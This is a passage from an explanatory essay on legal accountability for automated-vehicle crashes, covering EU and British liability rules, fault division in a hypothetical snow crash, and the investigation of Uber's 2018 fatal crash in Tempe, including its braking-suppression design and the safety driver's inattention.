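- Once Tomas has established a defect, the court must presume that it caused his injury if the injury is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
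- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, Tomas need only show that a defect or a causal link, whichever he cannot prove, is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The rule on complexity is probably the most important for learned driving systems, since it stops a company from winning merely because nobody can explain what its network did. If the evidence makes a defect likely, the company has to show there wasn't one.

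Under Article 11, the company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The failed simulations would make this defence very hard to use here. A manufacturer can also normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the cause was software under its control or its failure to supply a necessary safety update. Someone else's contribution to the accident does not reduce what the company owes Tomas, though his own fault may.

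The directive gives companies less protection than the American rule does when they make repairs. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, but courts must consider a recall or other safety intervention. A company might therefore hesitate to describe new software as a safety repair, which could make it harder for others to learn from the crash.

A correction published on 7 May 2026 changed the start of the new rules from products marketed "after 9 December" 2026 to those marketed "after 8 December". Under the original wording, neither the new rules nor the old directive covered products marketed on 9 December itself, because the old directive covered only products marketed before that date. Cars placed on the market from 9 December 2026 therefore come under the new rules, and cars marketed earlier stay under the old ones.

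That depends on each country passing its own law. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only about a third of member states had published drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. The delay matters because a person generally cannot rely directly on a directive when suing a private company.

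The European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022, which would have made fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a parliamentary debate that October in which Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. A leading centre-right member replied that the EU's AI Act already provided a full set of rules. The AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and sell AI systems, so it would not by itself compensate Tomas for his hip injury.

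### When a company commits a crime

A prosecutor has to meet a higher standard of proof than Tomas does. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) describes three ways of applying criminal law to an AI system. The law can treat the system as a tool of the person who used it to commit a crime, but this doesn't fit Tomas's case because nobody used the taxi to hit him deliberately. It can hold developers responsible for a crime that was a foreseeable result of their actions. Or it can treat the system itself as the offender, which would require a machine capable of moral agency and would leave open how to punish it.

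The most promising approach here is to argue that the accident was foreseeable, which puts the focus on the manager who postponed the retraining. The prosecutor would have to establish what the manager knew about the 3 failed tests and whether launching anyway was reckless or just poor judgment. This is harder with a learned system, because every such system fails some tests and somebody has to decide which failures are acceptable. A failure rate of 3 in 40 could be alarming or unremarkable, depending on how realistic the simulations were and how often people carry mattresses across the road.

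To convict the company under American federal law, prosecutors must also show that an employee committed the crime within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In Britain, a company can be guilty of corporate manslaughter if the way its senior managers organised its work was a substantial part of a gross breach of duty that caused a death. That offence would not apply in Tomas's case because he survived.

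Prosecutors have so far found little in crashes to use against companies. For example, they decided not to charge Uber over the death in Tempe. False statements are easier to prove, and the robotaxi company Cruise faced criminal penalties for what it told officials about a crash rather than for the crash itself.

Without specific rules, the human may be blamed by default. Singh and Singh say that Indian traffic law still assumes a human driver, so someone in the car could have to prove their innocence after a faulty software update.

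### Britain's route

Britain separates paying the victim from punishing the company. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person. Tomas would not have to prove that anyone was negligent or that the taxi was defective. The insurer could then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

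This moves the difficult lawsuit from an injured pedestrian to an insurance company, which has lawyers, engineers and possibly dozens of similar claims. But the insurer still has to prove its case, and Britain's product liability law is based on the old European directive and lacks the new presumptions. If recovery costs more than the claim is worth, the insurer may just pay and raise its premiums, leaving the manufacturer with little of the cost.

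The policy can exclude some claims by the insured person if they made prohibited changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. An injured third party still gets paid, but the insurer may be able to recover the money from the insured person.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds penalties for the company. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal. If the vehicle commits a traffic infraction, the Secretary of State can fine the company or order it to take steps to prevent another, without anyone having to identify the engineer who made the mistake. Regulations must set a maximum fine, which they may link to turnover. The government can add a daily sum while a breach of a regulatory requirement continues.

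Section 24 makes it an offence for the company to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to withhold safety information that it has to provide. The section covers information that would affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. For example, the taxi company could be committing this offence if it had to report its simulation results and left out the 3 failures. People convicted under this section could go to prison for up to five years, although the company would have a defence if it could prove it had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

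The maximum sentence rises to 14 years under section 25 if someone dies or is seriously injured in a dangerous incident of the kind that the missing information would have warned about. Prosecutors would have to show that the missing results pointed to a greater risk of hitting people carrying large objects, and that such a collision then happened. They would not have to prove that the manager's decision about retraining was reckless. The accused could escape this more serious charge by proving that the omission no longer significantly affected the risk by the time of the crash.

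Individuals can be prosecuted as well as the company. The government can require the company to name a person responsible for its safety information, and under section 26 that person also commits the offence unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent it. Senior managers are guilty if they consented to the offence or connived in it. These rules probably bring the liability approach closest to the aims of open investigation, because they punish concealment rather than error. However, they depend on the authorisation scheme, which has not started yet.

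### What a settlement can hide

Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter less than two weeks after she died in Tempe. Neither side disclosed the terms. The family did not have to wait years for a verdict, and Uber avoided a trial in which the family's lawyers could have questioned its engineers about the software and the decision to test it on public roads.

This seriously weakens the argument about documents. A court can force a company to disclose evidence only during a case, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to settle early. Even if the case continues, a judge may order the lawyers to keep technical documents confidential. The European directive requires countries to publish final judgments from their appeal courts, but this doesn't reveal cases that the parties settled.

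Supporters can reply that Uber had a reason to pay quickly because the family could sue, and that a secret payment still costs the company money. The settlement also bound only those who agreed to it. The NTSB continued its investigation and published detailed findings about Uber, and prosecutors decided for themselves whether to bring charges. Legislators can also limit secrecy. A Florida law, for instance, bars courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard and makes agreements to conceal one unenforceable.

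The reply works well for compensation and fairly well for deterrence. It works less well for explaining why crashes happen, since the public learned about Uber's failings mainly from a no-blame investigation. Making claims easier to win may worsen this problem, because a company that expects to lose has more reason to settle before anyone asks for its test results.

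## The case for making users answer for part of an accident

A company may have to pay for a crash that began with somebody else's decision. For instance, the owner may have switched the system on in weather its designers had ruled out, or slept through a request to take over. On the third view of accountability, people who put a car into a situation it was not designed for should answer for that choice, but not necessarily for the whole accident, since the company may have made the choice far too easy.

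Traffic law already divides duties between makers and drivers. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (McLachlan, Neil and colleagues, 2021) uses brakes as an example. The companies that design and fit the brakes must follow detailed technical rules, but the driver is responsible for braking at the right moment and doesn't need to know how the brakes work. With an automated driving system, the company takes over the decision to brake, but the user usually still decides whether to switch the system on.

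### Kinds of unusual deployment

The simplest case is using a system outside the conditions it was designed for, such as switching on a motorway system on a country lane. The user may do this deliberately, carelessly or, if the weather changes during the trip, innocently.

Ignoring a transition demand is harder to excuse, because the car has alerted the user to take over driving. But the user should answer for ignoring it only if they could have noticed it and had enough time to respond.

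Tampering includes hanging a weight on the steering wheel to fool a sensor that checks for hands, or installing software that removes a restriction. Neglected upkeep can be just as dangerous, even though it's unintentional. An owner might leave road salt caked on a camera or put off a software update for months. The Department for Transport expects that a missed update or an unsafe load could count as contributory negligence, the British term for a claimant's own share of the fault, and that courts would decide case by case.

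A user can also override the controls, for example by pressing the accelerator while the system is slowing down. This isn't always misuse, because the user may have seen a lorry approaching too fast from behind, and a car that ignored the pedal would be dangerous. Whether the user was at fault depends on what they could see and how they reacted.

Finally, a fleet operator might send driverless taxis into a hilly city in January without having tested them on ice. This resembles an owner switching the system on in snow, but the operator decides for hundreds of cars at once and has engineers to advise it. The passengers choose only the destination. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) argue in *Mind the Gaps* that a user whose car has no steering wheel or pedals cannot be responsible for the driving at all. Section 12 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government license operators of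 driverless journeys and give them general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems on the way.

### Why the user should carry a share

One reason is that users may know things the designers could not. An owner may know that a stone chipped the windscreen in front of the camera yesterday, or that bicycles carried on the back are blocking a sensor. The car cannot detect some of these facts. If only the owner could have prevented the accident, it seems odd to make others answer for it but not the owner.

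The other reason is deterrence. If the company pays for every crash, users can ignore the limits for convenience without paying for any crash that results. The company will probably pass that cost on to more careful customers through higher prices.

The deterrence argument is plausible but rests more on reasoning than on data. People inside the car already have a strong reason to avoid a crash, so the threat of paying damages may add little, except where the danger is mainly to pedestrians. Insurance weakens the threat further. When a British motorist causes an ordinary crash, the insurer pays the victim, and the motorist typically pays an excess and loses a no-claims discount, which together come to a small share of the cost of a serious injury.

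Singh and Singh describe a broad rule for user responsibility. A driver is not responsible for harm that a highly automated system causes within its stated use, but must answer for damage outside that use unless the driver took control immediately or the accident was unavoidable. Sartor and colleagues draw a similar line for cars at Levels 4 and 5. They would consider the user's liability only if the car had gone beyond its operating conditions or the user had asked the system to disengage. Both rules require users to know where the limits are, but a driver on an unfamiliar road may not know.

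### The British user-in-charge

British criminal law will be much narrower. Section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets three conditions for being a user-in-charge. The car must be an authorised automated vehicle with a feature authorised for use with a user-in-charge, that feature must be on, and the person must be in the car and in a position to control it but not controlling it. Someone who takes the wheel therefore becomes an ordinary driver again.

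Under section 47, a user-in-charge does not commit an offence that arises from the way the car drives, which includes its use of lights and signals. The immunity can continue after the user takes over. Suppose the car approaches a red light too fast and hands over control half a second before the line. The user is not guilty of running the light unless their own driving in that half-second fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributed to the offence. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) justify the immunity on the grounds that the government will have judged that the car can drive safely without a human watching the road, so it would be wrong to convict the human for what the car does. This matters all the more because many traffic offences require no guilty state of mind.

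Section 48 contains four exceptions:

- The user loses the immunity once the time allowed by a valid transition demand has run out. They get it back if the offence results from the car failing to deal safely with their lack of response, as its authorisation requires.
- The immunity does not cover offences that arise from where the car has stopped or parked, if the user has chosen to get out and leave it there.
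- It does not cover unpaid tolls and road charges.
- It does not apply if the feature is on outside its authorised locations and circumstances because the user deliberately interfered with the car's equipment, or knows that someone else did.

The last exception matters most for unusual deployment. If a user switches the system on in the wrong place and it works, they keep the immunity as long as nobody has tampered with the car. Under section 51, users also keep it if the government has changed or suspended the car's authorisation and they could not reasonably be expected to know.

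Under section 7, the government must also set rules for transition demands. As far as reasonably practicable, anyone who might legally be the user must be able to perceive the demand, including people with disabilities. The car must give the user enough time to prepare and take control, and must keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. When the time runs out, it must alert the user again, and it must deal safely with a user who has not responded. The Act sets no minimum number of seconds. The Department for Transport cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping that requires at least 10, but the draft of the newer global regulation left manufacturers to justify their own figure. In the hypothetical crash in the fog, a British court would be unlikely to treat a demand that gave Ruth one second as valid, so she would probably keep her immunity.

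The user-in-charge still has duties. Section 49 treats them as the driver under all other legislation, but does not attribute the car's own behaviour to them. They need a licence and insurance, must be sober and awake, and must make sure the load is secure and any children are wearing seat belts. They may watch a film on the car's built-in screen, which switches off when a transition demand begins, but they may not use a mobile phone.

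The person claiming the immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no transition demand had expired. If they argue instead that the car dealt unsafely with an expired demand, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution then has to disprove that argument beyond reasonable doubt.

Sections 53 to 55 add offences that could apply to a reckless user. Section 53 makes it a crime to use a car on the road with nobody in a position to control it, unless an authorised driverless feature is on and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. A user-in-charge who moves to the back seat to sleep could go to prison for up to two years, or for life if the car kills someone. Section 54 applies the same maximum sentences to a user-in-charge who switches the system on when it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user that the state of the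 car made this dangerous. Section 55 extends the existing offence of tampering with a vehicle to its driving software. The Department for Transport says the aim is to stop malicious interference, not legitimate modifications.

The immunity has limits. Section 47 refers only to offences, so an injured person could still argue that the user was negligent, although Milligan (2024), in *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, describes the immunity as covering civil claims as well. It also doesn't protect people using driver assistance, even if that is hard to supervise.

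Nobody can be a user-in-charge yet. The government cannot authorise any car until its statement of safety principles takes effect, and it plans to put that statement before Parliament in 2027, according to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The rules that make insurers pay have been in force since 2021, but they applied only to cars on an official list. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), writing for the law firm DAC Beachcroft, reported in June that the list was still empty.

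### An owner in the snow

Suppose the British scheme is in force and Hugh owns a car with a user-in-charge feature that the government has authorised for motorways in dry or wet weather, but not in snow. Snow has been settling for an hour when he joins the motorway and switches the feature on. The car loses track of the lane edge, drifts onto the hard shoulder and hits a broken-down van. Hugh and the van's driver are both badly hurt.

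In one variant, the car could have blocked the feature. It had already detected the snow and switched its traction control to a winter setting, but the manufacturer had not connected this information to the button that starts the feature. Hugh was careless, since he could see the snow too. But the manufacturer should carry most of the fault, because it could have prevented the crash with a simple check that would also have protected every other owner. The draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) support this view. Cars should drive themselves only within the limits of their design and should recognise those limits, and the company responsible for the car has to make sure that they do.

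If the check had existed and Hugh had installed software to bypass it, he would lose his criminal immunity and probably bear most of the fault.

In another variant, the screen displays a message that the feature is not suitable for snow, and Hugh presses "OK". He now knows about the limit and has chosen to ignore it, so his share should rise. How much it rises depends on when the message appears. A message that appears only in snow is informative, but if it appears every time, owners learn to press "OK" without reading it. A message that appears only in snow also creates a problem for the manufacturer, because a car that could detect snow well enough to display it could have refused to start the feature.

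In the remaining variant, the car gives no warning because it cannot detect settled snow, and snow is mentioned only in the manual, which Hugh has never opened. Most of the fault again seems to belong to the manufacturer, unless the dealer had told Hugh about snow when he bought the car. The manufacturer knew that it snows in Britain, and under the draft principles cars should also adapt to the weather. The argument from users' knowledge might seem strongest here, since Hugh knew it was snowing, but he could reasonably have thought that a feature that started normally was safe to use.

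Hugh has the same criminal immunity in all three variants because he did not tamper with anything. He might be guilty of using the car in a dangerous state if his tyres were bald or he had left snow packed over a camera, but snow on the road is not part of the state of the car.

The civil result could vary much more. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer that pays the van's driver must also pay Hugh for his own injuries, which ordinary compulsory insurance would not cover. The court would reduce his award for his share of the fault, and he would get nothing from the insurer if the accident was wholly due to his negligence in letting the car begin driving itself when this was not appropriate. This exclusion would not apply if Hugh had switched the feature on in clear weather and the snow had started later, because it covers only the decision to let the car begin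 driving itself. Even when the exclusion applies, the insurer has to pay other people, according to Browne Jacobson's *Insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*.

### Dividing a million dollars

Suppose the same crash happens in the United States, where most states use some form of comparative fault. A jury values Hugh's injuries at $1,000,000 and assigns 70% of the fault to the manufacturer and 30% to Hugh. His award falls by his share of the fault, so he receives $700,000 from the manufacturer and bears the other $300,000 himself.

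If the van's driver also has $1,000,000 in damages from injuries and was not at fault, the same split makes the manufacturer responsible for $700,000 and Hugh for $300,000. Hugh's insurer would pay his share, up to his policy limit. Some states let the victim collect the whole sum from either defendant. The manufacturer might then pay $1,000,000 and have to recover $300,000 from Hugh. If Hugh could not pay, the manufacturer would bear that loss instead of the victim.

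Hugh's own claim is more likely to fail, because in many states a claimant's fault can bar recovery altogether. The table shows what he would receive for his $1,000,000 of injuries under four rules.

| Rule in the state | Hugh 30% at fault | Hugh 50% at fault | Hugh 70% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| His share reduces the award but never bars it | $700,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| A share above half bars the claim | $700,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
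| A share of half or more bars the claim | $700,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Any fault bars the claim | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, still follow the last rule in negligence cases. Hugh would lose $700,000 in those states because of a mistake that the jury considered less than half as serious as the manufacturer's.

Where the law bars claims by anyone more than half at fault, raising Hugh's share of the fault from 50% to 51% costs him $500,000. Juries have no formula for choosing between those numbers. If his share is likely to be near half, the manufacturer therefore has good reason to look for every warning he dismissed, and much less reason to explain why its software lost the lane. Reducing the award in proportion to his share avoids this sudden drop, and seems fairer if the purpose is to make each party answer for its own part.

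### From a share of fault to a new design

A finding that Hugh was 30% at fault could reduce his award. It is more useful if the manufacturer also asks why he made that choice and whether the car could have made it harder. The main options are a clearer warning and a lockout that stops the feature from starting outside its operating conditions.

How courts divide fault affects which option the manufacturer prefers. Suppose juries usually give it 70% of the fault when there was no warning, but only 30% when the user dismissed one. Adding a warning then saves the manufacturer $400,000 on each $1,000,000 claim of this kind, even if just as many people crash. A lockout would prevent the crashes that begin this way, but it costs more to develop and annoys customers. If courts give too much credit for warnings, manufacturers will add them instead of lockouts. Courts could correct this by giving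 little credit for a warning when the car had enough information to refuse.

Building a rule into the vehicle is a much older idea than automated driving. McLachlan and colleagues call it "compliance through architecture". Since 1977, for example, British law has defined a moped partly by its maximum design speed, so manufacturers have had to fit a device that keeps the moped below that speed instead of relying on riders to obey a limit. An early scheme by the inventor Charles Adler used magnetic plates in the road to slow passing cars to 24 km/h.

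A lockout for snow is harder to design than a speed limiter because the car has to detect the snow. If the lockout triggers at every flurry, owners will look for ways round it. It also only prevents the feature from starting. If snow begins when Hugh is already on the motorway, switching the feature off at once would leave him in control of a moving car on a slippery road. The car would instead have to slow down, issue a transition demand while it could still detect the lane, and be able to stop safely if he did not respond.

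## How investigators work out why a crash happened

Someone has to work out why a car behaved as it did before a manufacturer can design a better lockout or a court can divide fault fairly. Supporters of open investigation assume that investigators can do this. The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe on 18 March 2018, is a good test of that assumption. Uber gave investigators its data, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the car did almost second by second.

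*Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2018) uses the same crash to illustrate accountability in the sense of explaining what happened.

### Six steps from data to recommendations

The designers, the company running the fleet and the regulator all have work to do in an investigation like this one. It has six steps:

1. **Secure the data.** The company preserves the car's logs, video, maps and exact software version before an update or another trip overwrites them, and gives investigators a copy. It also keeps test results, training records and managers' messages, which the fifth step will need.
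2. **Build a timeline.** Investigators put all the records on one clock and check them against each other.
3. **Replay the software.** The designers feed the recorded sensor data into the same version of the software. If it doesn't make the same mistake again, something is missing from the record.
4. **Run counterfactual tests.** A counterfactual test is a replay that changes one factor to see whether the accident would still have happened.
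5. **Trace each decision.** For every factor that made a difference, investigators find out who chose it, what that person knew and why the choice seemed reasonable.
6. **Recommend changes.** Each recommendation goes to someone with the power to carry it out, and the regulator checks whether other fleets have the same fault.

The fourth step is harder than the third because once the car brakes earlier in a replay, the recorded sensor data no longer match what its sensors would have detected. The pedestrian might also have moved differently. The designers then need a simulator, and its results depend partly on what they assume about the pedestrian.

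### What the car detected

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, including a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. A safety driver sat behind the wheel. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at roughly 45 mph, the speed limit, when Herzberg began to cross the road in the dark, pushing a bicycle. There was no crosswalk where she crossed.

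Uber played back the sensor data for the investigators, who produced the timeline on which this table is based.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
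| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car slowed slightly 1.5 seconds before impact because it had already planned a right turn, not in response to Herzberg.

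The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, but the recognition software never classified her as a pedestrian. The prediction software made this mistake much worse. Whenever her classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It then predicted her path from what objects of that type usually do. Vehicles and bicycles usually travel along their lane, and it assumed that unknown objects stay where they are. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software did not predict that she would cross the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

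Even if the software had classified her correctly, it might not have predicted at first that she would cross, because it did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict this only after tracking someone as a pedestrian for a while. Yet another part of Uber trained the safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and the drivers said they encountered them routinely. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

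The timeline also showed that the video from the car's forward-facing cameras was misleading. In it, Herzberg appears out of the darkness only about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much further than the video suggested. Uber supplied most of the other evidence, so it was important to check that independently too. Data from Volvo's own recording modules matched Uber's data about how the car had moved.

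### Why it did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and only hard braking could have prevented a collision. Uber had limited the car's deceleration to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what it could manage on that road. The company had also limited how quickly deceleration could increase, to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted deceleration.

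If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. Uber was worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the safety driver time to take over, although the car did not alert the driver when the second began. After the second, the car would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if this would prevent the collision. If braking could only make the collision less severe, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually. By the time the second ended in this crash, braking could not prevent the collision, so the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

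A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the effect of the one-second delay depended on the limit on how quickly braking could build up. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. Suppose Uber had allowed the car to brake just to soften a collision. If Uber had removed only the delay, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Relaxing only the limit would have made almost no difference, because just 0.2 seconds remained after the delay. Removing the delay and relaxing the limit to 20 metres per second cubed, as Uber later did, would have reduced the speed to about 23 mph. An investigator who changed only one of these settings at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered much.

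The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could both detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said the two systems' radars might interfere with each other because they used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Uber's system lacked some of the Volvo system's abilities, so the car was less able to prevent some collisions with Uber's system on than with it off.

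Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 scenarios, varying the speed and angle at which Herzberg walked. The brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 scenarios the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down substantially before hitting it.

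Uber also ran a counterfactual test with software from September 2018. The newer version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This is good evidence that failures of recognition and prediction helped cause the crash, but weaker evidence of the new software's general safety, because its developers knew exactly which crash it had to avoid.

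### The safety driver and her supervisors

While the car was moving on public roads, the safety driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact. Her final glance began about six seconds before the impact and ended one second before it. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet on which safety drivers logged unusual events, but the tablet had recorded no such activity. Records from a video service showed that her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

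The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from where it hit Herzberg. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time. An alert driver might have spotted her while still in the bend, so the NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and react.

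Green, in *Death By Uber Part 2*, questions whether an attentive driver would have avoided her. The Tempe police tested visibility by having an officer drive the car towards a colleague in dark clothes who was holding a bicycle. The officer could see the colleague from 637 feet, but was driving at only 5 mph. Green argues that this test was misguided, that the police misunderstood the research on reaction times, and that figures for ordinary drivers do not apply to people supervising a self-driving car.

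The first two criticisms weaken the Board's conclusion only slightly, because the Board made its own calculation from the recorded positions of the car and Herzberg. The third is more serious because the Board compared the safety driver with an attentive driver, but also found that people are very poor at watching automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. This driver had completed the route 73 times with the system on. A driver facing the road whose mind had wandered might also have braked too late. So it is fairly certain that watching a show removed her chance of preventing the crash, but much less certain that a typical safety driver would have prevented it.

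Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, because a new tablet made recording easier and the change let the company run more cars. Each car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this driver's. Uber had reason to expect a problem, because it had caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the others.

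Each of these decisions had a reason, but together they left the car dependent on one person's attention while Uber was removing the things that helped that person pay attention. Spotting such combinations is a safety manager's job, but Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations held the role as an extra duty and had no experience in safety management.

### What the Board concluded

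In its statement of probable cause, the Board lists the safety driver's inattention first and then Uber's management failings, which it attributes to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it names are that Herzberg was impaired and crossed away from a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transportation department did not oversee testing sufficiently. Tests of Herzberg's blood had found methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicated impairment.

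None of the Board's six recommendations concerned the safety driver personally. The Board asked NHTSA to require a safety assessment from every company testing these systems on public roads, and to evaluate the submissions. Only 16 companies had submitted the existing voluntary assessment, although 62 had permits to test in California alone. The Board also asked Arizona to require applications explaining how a company would manage crashes and inattentive drivers, and to have experts review them. It asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. Finally, it asked Uber to finish setting up a formal system for managing safety.

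The order of the causes is therefore a poor guide to where the Board thought change was needed. The Board addressed its recommendations to the organisations that could keep other drivers from ending up in the same position.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method that treats safety as a problem of control. People, companies and regulators each have to keep some part of a system within safe limits, and an accident happens when their controls are inadequate. This can happen even if nothing breaks, as when Uber's braking software followed its design exactly. The method gives less weight to the order of events, because a timeline makes an accident look like a chain in which one failure sets off the next.

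Nancy Leveson's model of accidents is called STAMP, and the procedure for investigating them is called CAST. The analyst first identifies the hazard and the limits that should have prevented it, then draws a diagram of who controls whom, with instructions going down and information coming back up. For each controller, the analyst asks what it should have done, what it did, what information it had, and why its actions made sense at the time. Finally, the analyst looks for problems that affect several controllers, such as poor communication or a gradual loss of caution, and recommends better controls.

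Applied to the facts in Tempe, the method produces a table like this one.

| Controller | What it had to control | Weakness in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The car | No alert until 0.2 seconds before impact, after many uneventful trips |
| Supervisors | The driver's attention | Video was available, but they seldom watched it |
| Uber's managers | The overall risk of testing | No safety department to assess how separate decisions combined |
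| Arizona | Companies testing in the state | No application required if a person was in the car |
| NHTSA | Vehicle safety nationally | Voluntary assessments, which the agency did not evaluate |

The main advantage is that the level above now helps explain the driver's inattention. The second row leads directly to a recommendation to look at the video more often. However, the table does not show how much each weakness mattered, and an analyst could keep adding rows indefinitely.

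Before the Board published its findings, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied eight methods to this crash in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* to find one that suited road accidents. One of the older methods, the fault tree, works backwards from an accident through the combinations of failures that could have produced it. They also tried Leveson's method and AcciMap, a diagram that links decisions and events at six levels, from equipment up to government policy. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen devised AcciMap in the 1990s.

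Only AcciMap and Leveson's method covered all six levels. AcciMap also reflected six of Rasmussen's seven principles about how accidents happen, more than any other method. It missed the gradual drift from safe to unsafe practice, because a static diagram cannot easily represent change over time. Stanton and colleagues rated it the most practical method and recommended it for road investigations. *Actor Map and AcciMap*, a related paper by Stanton and Salmon, used it to move attention from the driver and Herzberg to the wider influences that were necessary for the collision.

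The comparison is useful but not neutral. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria on which AcciMap did well came largely from its inventor, and they gave the practical scores themselves. The RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019) describes the exercise as expert judgment. AcciMap also has no fixed list of categories, so two analysts might draw different maps of the same crash. The study gives good reason to think that AcciMap gets investigators to look in more places than most methods do, but it did not test whether investigators who use AcciMap prevent more crashes.

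### Three designs for the same car

A structural causal model makes an analyst's assumptions more explicit. It consists of variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others, usually with a diagram of arrows running from causes to effects. If no path of arrows leads from a person's action to the crash, the model implies that the action could not have caused it.

With Pretschner, Kacianka (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, built a deliberately simple model of the Uber car in which every variable is either true or false. The car changes course if Uber's software, Volvo's emergency brake or the safety driver makes it do so. If it does not change course, it hits the pedestrian. The model then compares three designs:

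- **The driver can take over at any time.** The car changes course if the software, the emergency brake or the driver acts.
- **The driver's input goes through the software.** The car changes course if the software or the emergency brake acts, and the driver can only influence the software.
- **The driver has no control.** The car changes course only if the software or the emergency brake acts.

If nobody acts and the car hits the pedestrian, a counterfactual test changes the driver's variable from false to true, as if the driver had acted. Under the first design, the car changes course, so the driver's failure to act was a cause. Under the third design, the car still hits the pedestrian, so the driver was not a cause and cannot be accountable for the crash. Under the second design, the result is unclear until someone specifies whether the software can overrule the driver.

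Kacianka finds accountability clearest under the third design, where Uber is the only party left. Manufacturers might still prefer to keep a human involved, because they would then not be clearly accountable for the system's mistakes. A regulator could therefore use the model before any crash by asking a company to show which people its design would make accountable.

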